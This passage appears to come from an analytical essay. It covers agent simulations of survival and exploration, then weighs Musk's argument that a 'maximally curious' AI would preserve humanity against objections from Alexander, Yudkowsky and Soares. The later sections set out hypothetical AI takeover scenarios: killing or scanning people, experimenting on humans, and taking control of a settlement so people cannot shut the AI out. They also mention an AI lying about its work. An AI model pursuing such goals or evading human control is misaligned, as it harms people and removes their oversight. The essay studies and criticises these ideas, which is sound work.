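Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, removed the restart. Their simulated agents live on a grid of 25 squares, with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent can store up to 30 units of energy, uses one per step and dies permanently when it runs out. In one version, each source switches between full and empty with a probability of 0.2 per step, and an agent can see whether a source is full only while standing on it.

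The simulations compare three agents with different aims. An active inference agent minimizes expected free energy, which in this setting penalizes starvation and unreliable observations. A maximum occupancy agent keeps its future actions as varied as possible. It has five possible actions on every square while alive and only one after death, so it has reason to stay alive. The third agent maximizes its empowerment over the next five steps.

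The active inference agent has a setting, d, that controls how consistently it picks the best-scoring action. At d = 0.8, it survives about as long as the maximum occupancy agent.

| Agent | Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | Share of time on a food source |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum occupancy | 13.3 | 26% |
| Active inference, d = 0.8 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Active inference, d = 10 | Almost none | 99.8% |

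The maximum occupancy agent wanders when it has plenty of energy and heads for food when it has 15 units or fewer. The active inference agent lives longer when it explores less. It survives an average of 539 steps at d = 0.5 and 4,883 at d = 10. The empowerment agent also stays near one food source.

In this world, staying at one source is also the better way to learn which sources are full. An agent that checked a source one step ago has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, so it gains 0.72 bits per step by staying there, or 5.8 bits in eight steps. Walking to the other source takes eight steps and gains about one bit. The maximum occupancy agent, which keeps its behavior most varied, spends 26% of its time on food and gains at most one bit each time it checks a source. It therefore learns at most 0.26 bits per step, less than half as much as an agent that stays put.

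The simulation still does not isolate information seeking, because an agent can learn about food only where it can also eat. The active inference agent's score also favors reliable observations, whether or not they reduce its uncertainty. If a window in the middle of the grid showed whether both sources were full, an agent seeking information would have a reason to leave the food.

The empowerment result has a different limitation. The agent looks only five steps ahead, and the second source is eight steps from the first, so the agent cannot take it into account. Looking ten steps ahead would mean comparing almost 10 million action sequences instead of 3,125, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote considered too much computation. An empowerment agent that looked further ahead might behave differently.

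How strongly the active inference agent protects itself also depends on the penalty for death, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set at 100. With no penalty, the agent prefers near-starvation to being well fed unless d is high, much as AIXI can prefer death when all its rewards are negative. A penalty of about 1,382 would match the preference against death used elsewhere in the model, but it makes the agent so cautious that it explores very little. The researchers chose 100 because the agent then both survives and explores, so its balance between the two partly reflects their choice.

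### Does exploration raise empowerment?

*Active Inference* proposes that, in general, exploring to reduce uncertainty leads an agent to states with higher empowerment. The evidence is a calculation for one small maze, using beliefs that the researchers set by hand, so it shows that this can happen but does not measure behavior.

The maze is shaped like a T. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can enter either arm, which traps it there, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Before moving, it has one bit of empowerment, because it can't predict any difference between the two arms. After seeing the cue, it can predict a different result for each of its three actions, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Once it enters an arm, its empowerment is zero, because nothing it does will change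 what it observes.

The calculation assigns an information gain of one bit to the cue and zero to the arms, because it treats the outcome in an arm as a fresh coin toss. But under the rules of the maze, an agent that enters the right arm and finds cheese also learns where the cheese was.

| First move | Information gained about the cheese | Empowerment afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visit the cue | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
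| Enter either arm | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The same bit of knowledge can therefore come with more empowerment or with none. The hypothesis is plausible when the agent remains free to act on what it learns, but it fails when exploring means entering a trap. Whether it holds also depends on what counts as an observation. *Active Inference* notes that in a standard software version of the maze, the agent can also observe its own position. Each action then has a distinct result, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent explores.

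An experiment with people or language models could offer a similar choice, in which learning something requires an irreversible action. Some recent tests based on alchemy are designed to exclude this. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), an agent learns how potions change stones but can choose any starting stone at every step, so it never uses one up. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains language models in a game with meaningless element names, like *Tiny Pixels*, and the game's rules state that combining elements does not consume them.

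A small change to such a game would separate learning from keeping options open. Suppose players know they have one attempt left. They can make a human, which they already know how to do, or try a pair that they think is equally likely to work or fail. A player who wanted to learn would try the uncertain pair, because making the human would teach them nothing and they would have no attempts left in which to use it. A player who valued options for their own sake would make the human. If combining elements also used them up, the conflict could arise earlier, since a player with only one piece of clay could not both make a human and test an unknown pair with it.

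## Whether a curious AI would preserve humanity

Elon Musk has proposed that an AI's desire to learn could keep humanity alive. When he launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the universe, and that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious" one that sought the truth. He argued that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). Musk thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people.

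He preferred this plan to programming an AI with moral rules, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI with a programmed idea of good might switch to pursuing the opposite. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander (2023) quotes him calling curiosity "the best thing I can come up with from an AI safety standpoint".

### How the argument has changed

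Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI has to exist to understand the universe, so it has reason to spread intelligence and make it last. It would also want to see how humanity develops, and it would lose that information if it killed everyone. Musk had compared people with rocks in 2023. In 2026 he also compared them with the robots that might replace them, and he put more weight on what people might become.

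Musk no longer expects people to stay in charge. He told Patel that it would be foolish to assume anyone could control intelligence a million times greater than humanity's. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese report on his July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, adds that he did not dispute a 10–20% chance of AI ending humanity. He describes the benefits of a curious AI as "only probabilities".

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Musk does not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. That fairly describes some of Musk's remarks, but in the same interview he calls himself "very pro-human" and says he wants people to be "along for the ride". He also says he will tell Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness, an instruction that would be unnecessary if curiosity were sure to produce that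 result.

### The argument in three premises

1. Humanity is a rich source of information about what the AI wants to know.
2. Nothing that the AI could put in humanity's place would teach it as much.
3. A learner preserves sources of information that are rich and hard to replace.

The third premise needs a condition, because people use land, energy and materials that the AI could use to learn about something else. Let h be the information that the AI can expect to gain within its horizon only if humanity survives, and g the information it could gain only by using humanity's resources in another way. An AI that cares about nothing except learning preserves humanity if

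h > g

This is the loss from destruction, applied to people. The first two premises are reasons to think that h is large and g is small.

The best reason to think that h is large is that a living civilization keeps producing things that no record of it contains. A complete archive of music up to 1900 does not include the Beatles. If X_i is what happens in the i-th year of human history and the record ends in year t, then

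H(X₁, …, X_n) = H(X₁, …, X_t) + H(X_(t+1), …, X_n | X₁, …, X_t)

The last term is the uncertainty about the future that remains for someone who has memorized the whole record. If each new year adds three bits on average, watching for a century provides 300 bits that aren't in the record. The real figure would be far larger, because people keep reacting to one another's inventions.

Curiosity gives an AI a reason to preserve humanity only if it wants to know what people would do without its interference, which it can't learn by killing them. Suppose it gives even odds to a human city existing on Mars in 2100. It can wait and see, or it can kill everyone and be sure that there won't be one. If it is rewarded for being certain in 2100, it gains the same one bit of information either way. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and therefore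 empties it.

### Whether the AI would lose interest

Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally made colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before drowning. He expects an AI to tire of happy humans in the same way.

For a fixed question about human nature, the entropy ceiling supports him, and most of the answer may come from very few people. Suppose the AI wants to know what share of people have a certain trait, and initially considers every share equally likely. The calculation is the same as for the coin with an unknown probability of heads. Examining 4,000 people at random yields about 5.4 bits, and examining all eight billion yields about 15.8. The second four billion people add only half a bit. An AI with questions of this kind would have little use for most of humanity,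 even if it never finished answering them.

Questions about history are different, because new events keep adding uncertainty. But the AI could lose interest in humans while it still had things to learn about them, if something else would teach it more. Alexander suggests that after studying human flourishing for a thousand years, it might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

### Whether a simulation could replace people

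Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate the rest. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals because they are inconvenient, and run many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones.

The case for keeping the originals is that a simulation can't contain information about people that its makers never had. If its only inputs are a set of data D and some random numbers, its output is a garbling of D, so for an ideal reasoner

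I(Θ; simulation | D) = 0

A real AI could still learn from the simulation, because it can't work out everything its data imply just by thinking. But any gap in the data would carry over into the simulation, and running it more often would not fill the gap.

For example, suppose the AI wants to know whether people on other planets tend to form one state or several, and starts with even odds. A real settlement has a 75% chance of following the general tendency, so watching one yields 0.19 bits. The AI can also simulate any number of settlements, but there is a 10% chance that its simulator has a flaw that reverses the answer. Unlimited runs would leave the AI 90% sure, a gain of 0.53 bits. Watching the real settlement after that would add only 0.07 bits.

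In this example, the AI learns more from the simulations than from the settlers. The settlers still have some value to it, because they can reveal a flaw in the simulator that the simulator itself can't. The AI would keep them unless it could learn more than 0.07 bits by using their resources for something else. A more accurate scan would reduce their value further.

### What else the AI could do with the resources

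Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They write that "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths. A telescope or a particle accelerator might teach the AI more than a city would with the same energy.

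In his conversation with Patel, Musk replies that a curious AI needs scope as well as scale, meaning many kinds of intelligence and not just many copies of one kind. He argues that eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from people.

Diminishing returns support his view. Suppose the AI is already flipping the coin of unknown bias a huge number of times, and humanity's resources would allow it 1% more flips. The extra flips would add about 0.007 bits of information about the bias. The AI would learn more from almost any new subject, so if it had plenty of resources, it would do better to leave people alone than to take their resources to continue the same experiment.

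But the AI could use the resources for variety instead of more of the same. Patel suggested that it could make a million different varieties of robots. Musk's point about scope gives the AI a reason to keep humans while there is room for both them and the robots, but no reason to favor humans when it could learn more from a new variety of robot in the same space. The reply is also weakest early on. Humanity's share of the AI's resources may be tiny once the AI has spread through the solar system, but while it is confined to Earth, people use much of what it could otherwise have.

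Musk has since suggested that humans should also remain as a final safety net for digital intelligence, because nobody yet knows how robust it is. His view is reported in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of his December interview with *Tablet* magazine. A learner that might break down would have reason to keep people who could repair or rebuild it, but only until it had sturdier backups. Until then, the same people might also be able to shut it down.

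### Whether it would leave people undisturbed

In an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk compared humanity's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he thinks a superintelligence would probably mark out a boundary and otherwise leave people alone. In his view, humanity would be valuable to it as a sample of how a civilization evolves.

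An AI that wanted to know how people develop by themselves would have reason to leave them alone, since controlling them would spoil the observation. Other questions would give it reason to interfere. Suppose it sees that hunger and violence usually occur together and wants to know which causes the other. As with the two dials that always agree, watching might never settle the question, but starving some randomly chosen towns could.

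Alexander suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happens. He compares people in this position to fruit flies, which seldom benefit from the curiosity of the scientists who study them.

An AI with both kinds of question could leave one population alone and experiment on another. Judging by the numbers above, it could set aside half of humanity and lose only about half a bit of information on each question about common traits. It could also watch everyone first and experiment later, because it can make first contact with a society only once. Musk's reserve could therefore be the first stage of a longer plan.

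The comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence that a curious AI would preserve humanity. When Patel remarked that people try to understand the universe without expanding the chimpanzees' territory, Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. Many people who protect chimpanzees care about the animals themselves, so the protected zones do not show whether curiosity alone would lead people to protect them.

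### Surviving, living well and choosing

Preserving humanity can mean keeping it in existence, keeping people well, or leaving them to make their own choices. Musk's argument mainly supports the first, and an AI could do that in ways few people would want.

| What the AI keeps | Humanity survives | People live well | People make their own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans and records only | No | No | No |
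| A few thousand people in tanks | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone, with half in a control group that suffers | Yes | Half of them | No |
| A comfortable population that it manages closely | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reserve that it watches but never helps | Yes | Not necessarily | Within the reserve |

An AI rewarded mostly for learning about human biology has reason to choose the tanks, which require fewer resources than a planet, while one rewarded for learning how history continues has reason to choose the reserve. Because information gain contains no term for welfare, either AI would relieve a famine only if doing so taught it more than watching.

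People can also find an outcome interesting without thinking it good. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk would want to be there to see AI's effects even if they were bad for humanity. Musk has a theory that the world may be a simulation whose operators switch off boring versions. If he is right, wars and plagues have not led them to switch this one off.

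Patel raised a similar problem about truth. He pointed out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so an AI could be rigorous about physics and still serve terrible ends. Musk answered that those scientists were stuck in systems they could not escape and did not necessarily believe in. That may be true of many of them, but by saying so Musk concedes that their work alone did not make those systems better.

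### Which kind of curiosity the AI would have

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI is curious in exactly the way its designers intended. Alexander doubts that anyone could ensure this. Training rewards behavior that looks curious, and several different goals can produce the same behavior during training. An AI that explored ruins in Guatemala and sent probes to Neptune's moons might be pursuing any of those goals.

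A curious AI might want certainty, like the AI that empties the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate what it is studying. Or it might seek complexity, but define it so that random noise counts as more complex than humanity, and replace people with noise. The definition of information gain used earlier rules out this last case, because an agent learns nothing from noise that it already knows to be noise. But the definition helps only if training produces an AI that follows it.

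Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection: "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI." In their example, xAI told Grok in 2025 not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows how badly an instruction can go wrong, but it did not test what a curious AI would do with humanity.

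Musk replied to Patel that engineers need tools for tracing an AI's mistakes and deceptions back to the stage of training that caused them, if necessary down to individual neurons. He also expects future training to test AIs against physical reality, where they can't fake results. Patel pointed out that an AI could design a working engine and still lie to people about what it had done.

### The AI's options and other people's

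An AI that learns by watching people has some reason to leave them choices. Suppose a woman is choosing among eight occupations, and the AI thinks she is equally likely to choose any of them. Her choice gives it three bits of information. If it assigns her a job instead, it learns nothing about what she would have chosen.

This reason weakens as the AI gets better at predicting her. If it is 99% sure that she will become a teacher and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other seven occupations, it expects to learn only 0.11 bits from her choice. She still has eight options, and they may matter to her as much as before, but the AI would lose almost no information by taking them away.

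People's choices can also limit what the AI learns. They can deprive it of a result by refusing to take part in an experiment, or end its learning by switching it off. Suppose the door to a settlement has a single key. If the AI holds the key, the settlers can't leave and it can study them whenever it likes, but if the settlers hold it, they can shut the AI out. An AI that wants to keep its own options open should take the key. Its empowerment depends on its own actions and observations, so the settlers' options matter only where they affect those.

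In the December interview, Musk praised an idea he had heard years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, which was to have AI maximize the total freedom of action of all humanity, as long as people do not harm one another. An AI with this goal would have reason to leave the woman her eight occupations even if it knew which one she would choose, because other people's options would be part of its goal. Musk's original argument relied on the AI's curiosity to protect people.

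Total empowerment can still rise when some people lose options. Suppose three people each have eight options, or three bits of empowerment. If the AI gives one of them 128 options and cuts the other two to four each, the total rises from nine bits to eleven. The designer would also have to specify which options count, since choosing among a hundred identical rooms gives a person little freedom.

Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be maximally curious, and if it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop. If he made it curious from the start, he would permanently lose that control. Building the obedient AI first therefore keeps open the option of changing its goal, provided that it really does obey. But only whoever gives the orders has that option. Alexander hopes that many people will have their own AIs and that governments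 will still be able to enforce their laws, which would leave everyone else some freedom.
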